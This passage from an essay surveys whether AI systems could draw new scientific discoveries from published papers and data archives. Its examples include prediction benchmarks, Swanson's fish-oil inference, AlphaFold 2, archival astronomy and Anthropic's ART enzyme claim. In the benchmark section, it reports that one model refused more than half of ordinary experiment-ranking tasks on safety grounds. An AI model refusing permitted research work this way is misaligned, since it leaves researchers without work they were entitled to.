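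Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 ideas from an earlier project whose results nobody had put online. Researchers had spent over 100 hours on average carrying out each idea. Removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging because the answers can't have leaked, but it is weak evidence on its own.

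### Newer models with web access

In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), Tu, Liu and colleagues tested twelve newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The models ran as agents that could search the web, install scientific software and run computations for up to eight hours. In each of 116 tasks, an agent had to rank a set of experiments by their results, such as chemical reactions by yield. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and a reversed one scores −1.

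On the 100 tasks based on published papers, Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.48, but it refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed all of them and averaged 0.43. In a typical run, an agent ordered 64% of the pairs of experiments correctly. Astra did no better when it was allowed to reason for nearly five times as long.

The other 16 tasks came from unpublished laboratory work. Tu and colleagues tested thirteen agents, two of which were the same model run at different levels of effort, and twelve beat random ranking on these tasks. But their success depended heavily on what the laboratory had measured. All thirteen scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking ten battery electrolytes by conductivity. When the agents ranked eight such electrolytes by the range of voltages they withstand, the twelve that gave a usable answer scored between −0.55 and 0.07.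 The electrolytes were equally simple in both tasks, each consisting of a lithium salt in a single solvent.

These scores may understate how well the literature can predict new results, because the rules barred agents from using the results of similar experiments, whether they found them online or remembered them. A chemist or a superintelligence predicting a reaction's yield would normally start with the yields of similar reactions.

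### Why the scores can't be compared directly

| Test | Task | Score from guessing | Best AI score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Predict a result in one of three formats | About 10–13% | 25% | About 20% |
| Wen and colleagues, all pairs | Pick the better of two ideas | 50% | 77% | – |
| Wen and colleagues, harder pairs | Pick the better of two ideas | 50% | 64% | 49% |
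| Tu and colleagues, published experiments | Rank experiments by result | 0 | 0.48 | – |

Choosing between two answers is much easier than producing one, so the table does not show that AI research is three times as predictable as natural science. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions, almost every model did worse on the same experiments.

The choice of experiments also affects the scores. Scientists seldom run an experiment if they already know how it will turn out, so published results probably leave out many that the existing literature implies. Journals may also prefer surprising results, which are harder to predict. The results in Wen and colleagues' data could instead be easier to predict, because a paper that proposes a method usually reports that it beat the older ones. They checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate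 when the older idea had won. Tu and colleagues left out results that only rose or fell with one variable, and chose most of their published tasks partly by how difficult they were for GPT-6 Astra. Their averages therefore don't estimate how predictable experiments are in general.

Leakage, where a model has already seen the results it is asked to predict, could raise some of the scores. In 42% of the runs that Tu and colleagues scored on published experiments, the agent disclosed, as the rules required, that it recalled some results. Those runs did no better than the others, and the agents also succeeded on the unpublished experiments, so memory can't explain all of their success.

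### What a perfect score would look like

Even an ideal reasoner couldn't predict every result exactly, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this limit for machine-learning experiments. It gave models a description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project, then asked them to predict the experiment's score. It measured their errors relative to how much the score had typically changed from one experiment to the next.

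Predicting no change from the last experiment gave an average error of 0.61. Jaffe and Sherburn then repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each, and calculated that someone who knew the true average result would still be wrong by 0.21. Models have closed about half of this gap. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continues. Models may be closer to the lowest possible error than this suggests, because the 0.21 doesn't include variation in how a programmer might implement the same description.

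There is a lower ceiling for a predictor that has only the published record. Suppose an ideal reasoner could predict 60% of a set of results from the record, and repeating the experiments shows that 95% are reproducible. The missing 35% would depend on facts that nobody had recorded. Researchers can measure the 95% by repeating experiments, but to measure the 60% they would need the ideal reasoner. What they can do is show that it is at least as high as the best score so far, provided that no answers leaked. (Jaffe and Sherburn's models can't be used for this, because they saw fresh results from the same project.)

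### A weak predictor or a missing fact

A predictor can score low because the literature lacks the necessary information or because the predictor failed to use it. We can't tell which from the overall scores, though some details suggest the predictors were weak.

The clearest case is GPT-4.1, whose score rose from about 52% to 77% after Wen and colleagues trained it only on results that were already available. Those older results must have contained useful information that the model wasn't using before, so its first score badly underestimated how well the literature can predict new results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training can match or beat much larger ones at comparing ideas.

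In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed language models a series of published results from biology and asked how likely a given hypothesis was to be true. The models did about as well as someone who ignores the evidence and always gives the overall share of hypotheses that are true. They were also systematically underconfident, which is a fault in the models, because more extreme probabilities based on the same evidence would have scored better.

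Some of the errors Tu and colleagues found were simple mistakes. Three agents used similar calculations to rank ligands, molecules that attach to a metal catalyst, by how well a reaction worked with each. One agent scored 0.83 and the other two scored −0.43. The agents had modeled different molecules, since one had built a ligand with the wrong three-dimensional shape and another had left out hydrogen atoms.

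The agents also tended to assume that a result rises or falls steadily with temperature or concentration, more often than the real results justified. In one task, they ranked the resistance response of a strain sensor at four temperatures. Ten of the thirteen agents assumed a steady trend and scored 0.22 or −0.22. Opus 5.5 instead modelled the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.98. This suggests that the record contained enough to get the answer. Luck may have helped, since Opus 5.5 reported low confidence in its ranking, and on another task five runs of a single agent scored anywhere from 0.24 to 0.98.

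It is harder to show that a fact was missing. Researchers could measure the quantity that seems to be missing, give it to the predictor and see whether the prediction improves. For the electrolytes, this might be the voltage at which each solvent starts to break down on the laboratory's electrode. If the agents then ranked the solutions correctly, researchers could search the literature to see whether anyone had published those voltages or something that implied them. If the agents still failed, the cause would be the predictor or some other missing fact.

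In a similar test, Sehwag and colleagues had specialists list facts from the literature that would help with each question. Giving models the list raised their accuracy by only about three percentage points. The models already knew more than 70% of these facts when asked about them directly, yet most did better when the list included the facts they knew than when it left them out. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy usually fell. They evidently had trouble working out which facts were relevant. But human experts, who also answered with and without the list, scored about 20%, so many of the results may have depended on something nobody had yet measured.

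## Conclusions nobody has drawn from published papers

Two published findings sometimes imply a third that nobody has noticed, because the people who know one finding don't read about the other. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such conclusions undiscovered public knowledge. In 1986 he published one that suggested a possible treatment for a circulation disorder, without doing any experiments.

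### Fish oil and cold fingers

In Raynaud's syndrome, small arteries in the fingers close up in the cold, and the fingers turn white and numb. *EpiphaNet* describes how Swanson connected the syndrome to fish oil. He searched for papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for papers on these blood properties whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's. Some reported that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. In the trial *Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease* (1984), for example, patients with narrowed arteries had thinner blood after seven weeks on fish oil. Other papers reported that fish oil made platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, less likely to clump.

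Swanson's argument used 25 papers on how fish oil changes blood and 34 on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. No paper was in both groups, and nobody had cited the two groups together. But the search was less systematic than this suggests. Swanson later explained that he had found the connection by accident, and *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that he had Raynaud's himself.

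Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients with Raynaud's phenomenon to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Only patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease benefited. Among these patients, the cold no longer set off an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil.

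The evidence that fish oil helps Raynaud's is weak. The doctors gave a p-value of 0.05 for the last comparison, which covered 20 patients. But if fish oil did nothing and six of those patients were going to improve anyway, at least five of the six would land in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment for Raynaud's.

Swanson's paper probably didn't prompt the trial. The doctors first reported their results in April 1988, and they said they tried fish oil because it improves how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. Swanson cited the trial as support for his method in a 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, and elsewhere described it as independent work. A British group had tried something similar even earlier, reporting in 1985 that it had given 21 Raynaud's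 patients evening primrose oil, which supplies a different fatty acid. So specialists reached the same idea within about two years without Swanson's help. This makes the trial a fairer check on his conclusion, but it also means that his reading saved little time.

### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. One was that low magnesium promotes spreading depression, a wave of reduced brain activity that probably causes the visual disturbances of migraine. Later trials have mostly found that magnesium supplements modestly reduce the number of attacks, although a 1996 trial found no benefit.

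But the idea that magnesium could stop migraine attacks was already in print. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, recalls that K. H. Simon had claimed in 1967 to stop them with magnesium injections, in six sentences of a book on the pharmacology of magnesium. In 1973 H. Vosgerau reported the same success in ten patients, in a German journal. His article received only two citations in the next fifteen years. Swanson discussed it in 1988 along with two neglected papers from 1985, and the three then received about 57 citations in ten years. All but two of the articles that cited them also cited Swanson.

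A superintelligence that had read everything would have known about Vosgerau's ten patients. Ten patients with no comparison group don't prove much, so it would still have had to decide whether to believe him. The eleven indirect connections gave a reason to take him more seriously.

### Too many connections

Swanson's method is called A–B–C. If some papers connect A (fish oil) to B (thick blood), and others connect B to C (Raynaud's), then A may affect C. A searcher can start with a disease and look for any substance that might treat it, which is called open discovery. In closed discovery, the searcher already suspects that a particular substance affects a particular disease and looks for what might connect them. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with these searches.

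The main difficulty is that almost everything is connected to almost everything else. Ten thousand concepts make about 50 million pairs, most of them worthless. Swanson counted 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substance names in the index of the US National Library of Medicine, which make over 300 million pairs. He took 846 pairs from a random selection, and a search of titles from 1965 to 1987 found nothing on 789 of them, so a lack of research on a pair is not evidence of a missed discovery.

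Suppose one pair in 100,000 is a useful treatment, so about 3,000 are undiscovered. A program that recognised all of them and wrongly accepted only one useless pair in a thousand would also produce about 300,000 false leads, so only about 1% of its suggestions would be right.

Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, tried to rank the suggestions. He built a network of 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other terms from nearly 13 million medical records, and linked any two that appeared in the same record. Each term had 193 direct links on average. Some had far more, because "blood" appeared in 17.5% of all records, and a single link to a term like that connects a disease indirectly to most of the network. Wren therefore scored each link by

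score = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

where P(A) is the share of records that mention A. If two terms each appear in 10% of records and have nothing to do with each other, they should appear together in 1%, which gives a score of 1. A higher score means that they appear together more often than chance would explain. In one version, Wren scored an A–B–C connection by the weaker of its two links.

A ranking based on word counts put fish oil 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th on the list for migraine. Picking one item out of 1,025 takes about ten bits of evidence. The word counts didn't provide that evidence, so a reader would have to get it from what the papers say.

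### Why finding fish oil again proves little

Researchers who build these programs usually test them on Swanson's examples, because few other discoveries are known to have come from reading alone. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* used three "classic" ones: fish oil, magnesium, and a link between the painkiller indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease. The program in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986. It ranked fish oil 141st for Raynaud's at first, and 45th after the researchers added a trained filter, changed the ranking rule and limited which kinds of concept could count.

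Such results are weak evidence that a program could discover anything new. The researchers know the answer, so they can adjust the filters until fish oil ranks higher. A closed test gives the program both the substance and the disease, so it only has to find what links them, which is easier. Three examples are also too few to estimate a success rate. Nor do the tests show whether the 44 suggestions ranked above fish oil were missed treatments or nonsense, which a doctor would want to know before trusting the list.

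### Predicting what later papers would report

A back-test is harder to rig because the program has to predict many discoveries at once. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues turned the words in 3.3 million materials science abstracts into lists of numbers, based only on which words appeared near each other. They then ranked materials by how close their numbers were to those for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. When they used only abstracts from before a given year, the top 50 materials not yet studied as thermoelectrics were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years, but only three times as likely as materials whose calculated electronic structure already made them plausible candidates. The test also didn't measure whether the materials worked well once studied.

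In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger system from Sony AI. It uses a network of about 7 million published biomedical facts, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease, to predict which facts will be reported next. They gave it the literature up to 1990, 2000 or 2010 and measured what share of the facts first reported over the next ten years it had predicted. That share fell by only about 8% from the start of the decade to the end and stayed well above the roughly 24% they got by randomly shuffling the system's scores.

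Hakken includes a language model released in 2024, whose training data may have described the discoveries Hakken was supposed to predict in these tests. Besold and colleagues call this very unlikely, but that is hard to accept when the cutoff is 1990. However, an earlier version without a language model did about as well on a separate test with a cutoff of 2020, so the network of facts must contain much of the predictive information.

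The other weakness is that the back-tests don't count wrong predictions, because a prediction that nobody has confirmed might still be true. The 2020 test does count them, but its pairs can't have been typical. Random guesses achieved a precision of about 18%, yet only a tiny fraction of the 32 billion possible pairs of Hakken's 254,806 concepts have any known relation. Hakken was therefore mostly choosing among pairs that turned out to be related, which is much easier than finding those pairs.

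In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested a program that generates questions rather than conclusions. It processed 2,512 papers on the atmospheres of distant planets, none later than 2020, and produced ten questions. By 2026 astronomers had answered two, partly addressed seven, and raised the tenth themselves without settling it. One question was whether the planet HD 209458 b really had as little water as a 2017 paper claimed. The program only raised the question, and three later analyses by astronomers found that the planet had more.

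A score of ten out of ten is less impressive than it sounds. In a larger test, later papers at least touched on 96% of the questions a language model produced when simply asked for some, so that model would score ten out of ten about two times in three. The share of questions that later papers answered is more informative. It was 39% when a program first looked for conflicts and weakly supported claims in the papers, 15% for the language model alone, and 11% for questions made from random templates. But the exact percentages are unreliable, because two people who judged the outcomes hardly agreed (κ = 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

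Spotting a conflict between papers is difficult. In Mao's companion paper, *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an expert reviewed the 16 most promising conflicts the program had found, and only one was a real contradiction. In seven of the others, the two papers supported each other.

*MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) treats a new hypothesis as a research problem plus one or more "inspirations", earlier papers that provide a missing idea. If a hypothesis needs k inspirations and there are N papers to choose from, there are about N^k combinations to consider, which is 10²¹ for three inspirations and ten million papers.

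Yang and Bing trained a small language model to identify the papers that inspired a given paper, one at a time. Given 15 candidates, it picked the right one 54% of the time, where guessing would succeed 7% of the time. But when it ranked 3,035 candidates, the right one came 813th on average, compared with about 1,518th in a random order. All 3,035 had inspired some paper in the test, so a search of the whole literature would include far more irrelevant papers.

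### Hypotheses that reached a laboratory

Besold and colleagues used Hakken to generate 1,543,297 hypotheses about ageing. Biologists picked three, and a contract laboratory confirmed two: the gene TP53 affects the activity of another gene, BAMBI, and the enzyme RAF1 affects the gene TNF. The laboratory did not confirm the third, an effect of SOAT1 on STAT3. Besold and colleagues say nobody had previously documented either confirmed link. But TP53 influences hundreds of genes, so a gene chosen at random might also have responded. Since the biologists chose which hypotheses to test, the two successes are weak evidence of how many of the other 1.5 million are true.

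In February 2025 Google described its AI co-scientist, in which several copies of its Gemini language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes. One of these was binimetinib, which doctors had already tried in leukaemia patients. Another was KIRA6, a compound that blocks a protein already proposed as a target for this disease in a 2016 paper. The AI co-scientist also suggested drugs for liver scarring, and a Stanford laboratory found that some of them worked on lab-grown liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that all of these drugs were already known to act against scarring.

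In the best-known case, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species by taking tails from several kinds of virus. Before publishing this, they asked the AI co-scientist how the DNA spreads, and within two days it gave their answer as its top hypothesis. It had their 2023 paper, which reported that these pieces of DNA take virus tails, so the remaining step was short. But specialists had taken years to reach it, so the case is fairly good evidence that published papers can contain an answer experts have missed. Nobody needed to test the hypothesis afterwards, because the experiments were already done.

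In May 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse announced Robin, a system that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris. Researchers tested its first suggestions on cells, and Robin used the results to choose more. It arrived at ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which made the cells clear more debris. A 2015 paper had already suggested blocking the same family of enzymes in the wet form of the disease. Robin's conclusion also depended on new experiments at each stage, so it doesn't show what a system could conclude from reading alone.

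In all of these drug cases, the evidence comes from tests on cells or tissue. These tests do not show that any of the drugs helps patients with the disease in question, and most substances that work on cells fail in people.

### Longer chains

Fish oil and Raynaud's are two links apart. A far better reader might find conclusions that require ten links, which no human would notice because the papers come from ten different fields. But if each link is 90% likely to hold, and the links are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

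0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Yang and Bing found a similar decline. A language model that had to propose a whole hypothesis in one attempt succeeded 9.5% of the time when the hypothesis needed one inspiration, 1.2% when it needed two and 0.2% when it needed three.

A superintelligence could make a long chain of inferences more reliable by checking each link more carefully. If each link has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of ten holds about 90% of the time. Mathematicians can trust proofs with thousands of steps because each step is certain. In medicine, the reliability of a link depends partly on whether the published experiments were sound, which a reader can't always tell.

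A chain can also lead to a false conclusion when every link is true. Oestrogen improves cholesterol levels, and people with better cholesterol levels have less heart disease, yet women who took the combined hormones in the Women's Health Initiative had more heart disease than those on placebo. The hormones had other effects that the chain left out. Most A–B–C connections also ignore quantities. Fish oil might thin the blood, and thinner blood might help people with Raynaud's, but the thinning could be too slight to make a noticeable difference.

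Several separate chains of reasoning to the same conclusion support it better than one long chain. If Swanson's eleven connections between magnesium and migraine were independent and each had a 20% chance of being right, there would be a 91% chance that at least one was right. Several of them involve blood vessels, so they aren't fully independent, and a correct mechanism may have too small an effect to matter. But a superintelligence could collect far more of these partial arguments than Swanson did by hand.

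Errors in a long chain also matter less if someone can test its conclusion, because one trial of the proposed treatment checks all ten links at once. If 35% of such conclusions were right, a laboratory would need about three trials for each success. Today, only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved.

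## Discoveries made in archived datasets

A scientific paper reports only what its authors noticed in their data, so someone who reexamines the data may find things that no paper mentions. Astronomers and biologists now keep archives so large that nobody has looked closely at most of their contents. The most famous success with archived data is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. People cite it as proof both that a great discovery can lie hidden in public data and that discoveries depend on decades of measurement.

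### How related proteins reveal a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, usually a few hundred long. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen's group unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and watched it refold by itself, which suggested that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. Reading a sequence is cheap, but measuring a shape, typically by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years.

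Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein, which fold into almost the same shape. Suppose residues 12 and 85 touch in the folded chain. If a mutation makes residue 12 bulkier, the protein may fit together badly until another mutation makes residue 85 smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. Suppose also that each is bulky in half of the known versions, and that in 90% of versions exactly one of the two is bulky. Knowing whether residue 12 is bulky then gives 0.53 bits of information about whether residue 85 is, compared with zero if the two varied independently.

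Biologists were using this idea by the 1990s, but the correlations misled them. If residue 85 also touches residue 140, and that pair varies in the same way, residues 12 and 140 will match in 82% of versions even if they are far apart. Around 2010 several groups dealt with this by fitting all the positions at once, with a formula from statistical physics:

P(sequence) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ))

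Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ reflects how common each amino acid is at that position, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between positions i and j. Pairs with strong direct links usually touch. A chain of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs and nearly two million values of J, so the method needs many sequences. The sequences also have to be varied, because closely related ones, such as the human and chimpanzee versions of a protein, agree mostly through common ancestry.

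In 2011 Debora Marks, Chris Sander and colleagues used this method to predict the shapes of 15 proteins, mostly from sequences alone. Over at least two-thirds of each chain, the predictions had errors of 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms. Neighbouring residues are about 3.8 ångströms apart, so the predictions showed the overall fold but were too rough for most drug design.

### What AlphaFold 2 added

DeepMind also used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures that opened in 1971 with seven entries. It held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The archive's American managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, or about $17 billion for all 170,000.

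AlphaFold 2 first searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and aligns them. It keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of residues, and a neural network repeatedly uses each table to update the other. The network's design favours consistent geometry: if residue A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. A final stage places the residues in three dimensions, and the program then runs the result through the network again to refine it. The network learned for itself which patterns of mutation mean that two residues touch, by comparing its predictions with measured structures. DeepMind then had it predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences and trained it on the confident parts of those predictions.

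Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested predictions every two years on proteins whose structures experimenters have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. The main score averages the percentages of residues placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. CASP's organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the chain was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best team.

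One of the test proteins came from Andrei Lupas's laboratory in Tübingen, which had held X-ray data on it for almost ten years without being able to work out its structure. Using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, the group solved the structure in about half an hour.

AlphaFold predicts the final shapes of many proteins but doesn't show how a chain folds into them, so Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) is only partly right to credit it with cracking the protein-folding problem. The program is also much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 relatives of a protein, which confirms that much of its information comes from evolution. It estimates its own reliability well, so a biologist knows which parts of a prediction to test. In human proteins, it rated its predictions as confident for 58% of residues.

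### Whether the answer was already in the data

The 2011 results show that public sequences already contained enough information to infer rough protein shapes, so a better analyst could probably have inferred accurate ones well before 2020. The archive of structures may also have been larger than necessary. Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, and found that training it on 10,000 protein chains, under 8% of the training set, gave nearly the same accuracy as using the full set. The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 structures in about 1999.

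But a superintelligence in 1999 would have lacked the sequences. Public databases then held fewer than a million protein sequences, while the largest collection that AlphaFold 2 searched had more than two billion. The OpenFold team also drew its 10,000 chains from a later, more varied archive. Some of that variety came from the US Protein Structure Initiative, which measured thousands of structures between 2000 and 2015. It deliberately chose many proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, so that other researchers could model related proteins.

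A superintelligence could perhaps have produced AlphaFold's results five or ten years earlier from public data. It could not have done so in 1980 from the literature alone unless it could calculate folding from physics, which people have managed only for small proteins. AlphaFold was trained on a hundred thousand measured protein structures in one format and billions of related sequences, and few other fields have comparable data.

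### Old recordings of the sky

In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported a radio burst less than five milliseconds long that the Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded in 2001. An undergraduate, David Narkevic, found it while searching the recordings for single pulses. Gas between the stars delays low frequencies more than high ones, by

delay ≈ 4.15 ms × D × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²)

where f₁ and f₂ are the lower and upper frequencies in gigahertz and D measures the electrons along the way. For this burst D was 375, which spread its arrival over about a third of a second. The Milky Way could account for less than a tenth of that, so the burst seemed to come from far outside it.

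Many astronomers doubted this, especially after others found 16 similar signals in the Parkes archive that came from Earth. (In 2015 astronomers traced such signals to people opening the observatory's microwave ovens while they were still running.) Four other distant bursts, reported in 2013, made the case much stronger, and in 2017 astronomers located the source of a repeating one in another galaxy. The old recording revealed what are now called fast radio bursts, but astronomers needed new observations to establish what they were.

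NASA's Kepler telescope measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars about every half-hour from 2009 to 2013 to detect planets passing in front of them. In 2017 Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on about 15,000 signals that people had already labelled. They ran it on 670 stars known to have several planets and found a signal that earlier searches had missed. It came from Kepler-90i, the eighth planet found around its star.

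A more recent candidate is HD 137010 b, a planet about the size of Earth. Alexander Venner and colleagues described it in January 2026, using data the same telescope recorded in 2017 during its second mission. Volunteers had noticed a single dip in the star's light. One dip can't establish how long the planet takes to orbit, so somebody will have to observe the star at the right time to confirm the planet.

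The infrared telescope NEOWISE searched for asteroids for a decade and recorded nearly 200 billion detections. Matteo Paz, a Californian high-school student, wrote a program that searches those detections for objects whose brightness changes. In 2025 Caltech reported that the program had flagged 1.5 million possible new variable objects, most of which are still unconfirmed.

### Old sequences

Laboratories deposit the raw sequences behind their papers in public archives. In 2022 Robert Edgar, Artem Babaian and colleagues searched 5.7 million of these datasets for a gene that RNA viruses use to copy themselves. They spent less than $24,000 on computing and found about 132,000 new species, compared with roughly 15,000 known before. In 2024 a Chinese-led group reported about 162,000 potential species after searching with a neural network that could recognise more distant versions of the gene.

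Biologists have also used sequence archives to study how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. CRISPR systems store short pieces of invaders' DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences. In *Planetary-scale metagenomic analysis reveals CRISPR targeting dynamics across ecosystems*, Roux, Neri and colleagues (2026) used known repeats to collect 794 million spacers directly from raw data.

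Other searches found things that didn't fit existing categories. In 2024 Ivan Zheludev and colleagues reported nearly 30,000 "obelisks", loops of RNA about 1,000 letters long that resemble no known virus. They confirmed one in a laboratory strain of a common mouth bacterium. In *TIGR-Tas* (2025), Faure, Saito and colleagues started from the part of the CRISPR protein Cas9 that holds its guide RNA, looked for proteins with a similar shape or sequence, and found a new family of systems that use RNA to find DNA. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* reports that researchers can reprogram these systems to target any DNA sequence.

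### The enzyme system credited to Claude

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that its AI, Claude, had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in public databases over 21 hours, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and selected 20.

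One agent reading a stretch of raw DNA noticed a sequence that recurred at regular intervals beside a reverse transcriptase and an unfamiliar partner gene. The agent's instructions had not mentioned repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. Anthropic named the system ART. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software misses such patterns because it sorts sequences only by features chosen in advance.

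Most of the data were old. The system is in the genome of MarsHill, a virus that infects bacteria, and other scientists published that genome in 2021. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that their paper had already described the enzyme and a noncoding region beside it. Published measurements of a related virus showed that the repeats were very active, supplying up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. New experiments by Anthropic's scientists then indicated that the repeats produce separate short RNAs. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does.

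Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist formerly at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the systems. His group had also analysed the viral RNA data from a 2022 experiment that Claude's agents retrieved. Mestre worries that Anthropic used his work to train later models, though he says he can't be sure. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team can't read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication.

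The dispute matters a lot for how much credit Claude deserves, but less for what the archive contained. If Mestre is right, people had recognised the system before Claude did, and they too had identified its repeats from old RNA data.

Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic reran the search ten times with the same system and instructions, and none of the runs found the repeats. This is mild evidence against Mestre's suspicion, since a model that had memorised his results would have had them available in every run. It also shows that the search was unreliable, since ten failures in a row would happen only about one time in twenty if each run had a 26% chance of success.

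A follow-up test suggests that models sometimes miss the repeats because they don't read a long enough stretch of the DNA. When Anthropic pasted the DNA into the question, its four most capable models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time. When it supplied the same DNA in files along with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of its attempts that model never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. Public archives therefore probably contain other patterns that current AI systems could recognise but have not looked at.

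### When archives yield discoveries

These discoveries came from dense, uniform archives. Kepler observed the same stars with the same camera for four years, and entries in the Protein Data Bank give atomic positions in a standard format. A program can compare millions of such records without guessing how each laboratory did its work.

The signal also has to stand out from the noise. A planet blocks a share of its star's light equal to (planet's radius ÷ star's radius)², which for the Earth and the Sun is 84 parts per million. Kepler's measurements of a quiet Sun-like star scattered by about 30 parts per million over a 6.5-hour transit, so n transits give

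signal ÷ noise = (84 ÷ 30) × √n = 2.8√n

Astronomers required a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.1 to keep chance signals out of such a large search. Reaching it takes seven transits, or seven years for a planet with the Earth's orbit, but Kepler's main mission lasted four years. A superintelligence that modelled the star's flickering well enough to cut the scatter by about a fifth could find the planet in four transits. A planet half as wide would produce a signal a quarter as strong, so the superintelligence would have to remove about four-fifths of the scatter.

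Most of the successful searches produced results that were easy to check. CASP's organisers could compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures that experimenters were measuring anyway, and astronomers could look for more radio bursts. Where checks are slow, unconfirmed candidates accumulate, as they have with NEOWISE.

| Find | Age of the data when found | What it was | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
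| Kepler-90i | 4–8 years | Known kind | Statistical tests on repeated dips |
| HD 137010 b | 8 years | Known kind | Needs another dip |
| NEOWISE variables | Up to about a decade | Known kind | Mostly unconfirmed |
| RNA viruses | Up to more than a decade | Known kind | Presence of the viral copying gene |
| CRISPR spacers | Varies | Known kind | Position between known repeats |
| Fast radio bursts | 6 years | New kind | More bursts and a host galaxy |
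| Obelisks | Several years | New kind | Found in a laboratory strain |
| TIGR systems | Varies | New kind | Worked in laboratory tests |
| ART | 5 years | Probably a new kind | Makes short RNAs; function unknown |

Five of these nine discoveries are new examples of a known kind of object, four are new kinds, and none is a law. AlphaFold 2 doesn't fit any of these groups. It learned a general relation between protein sequence and shape, but the relation is spread over some 93 million parameters, and nobody can write it down as a rule. The list isn't a random sample, and it leaves out searches that found nothing.

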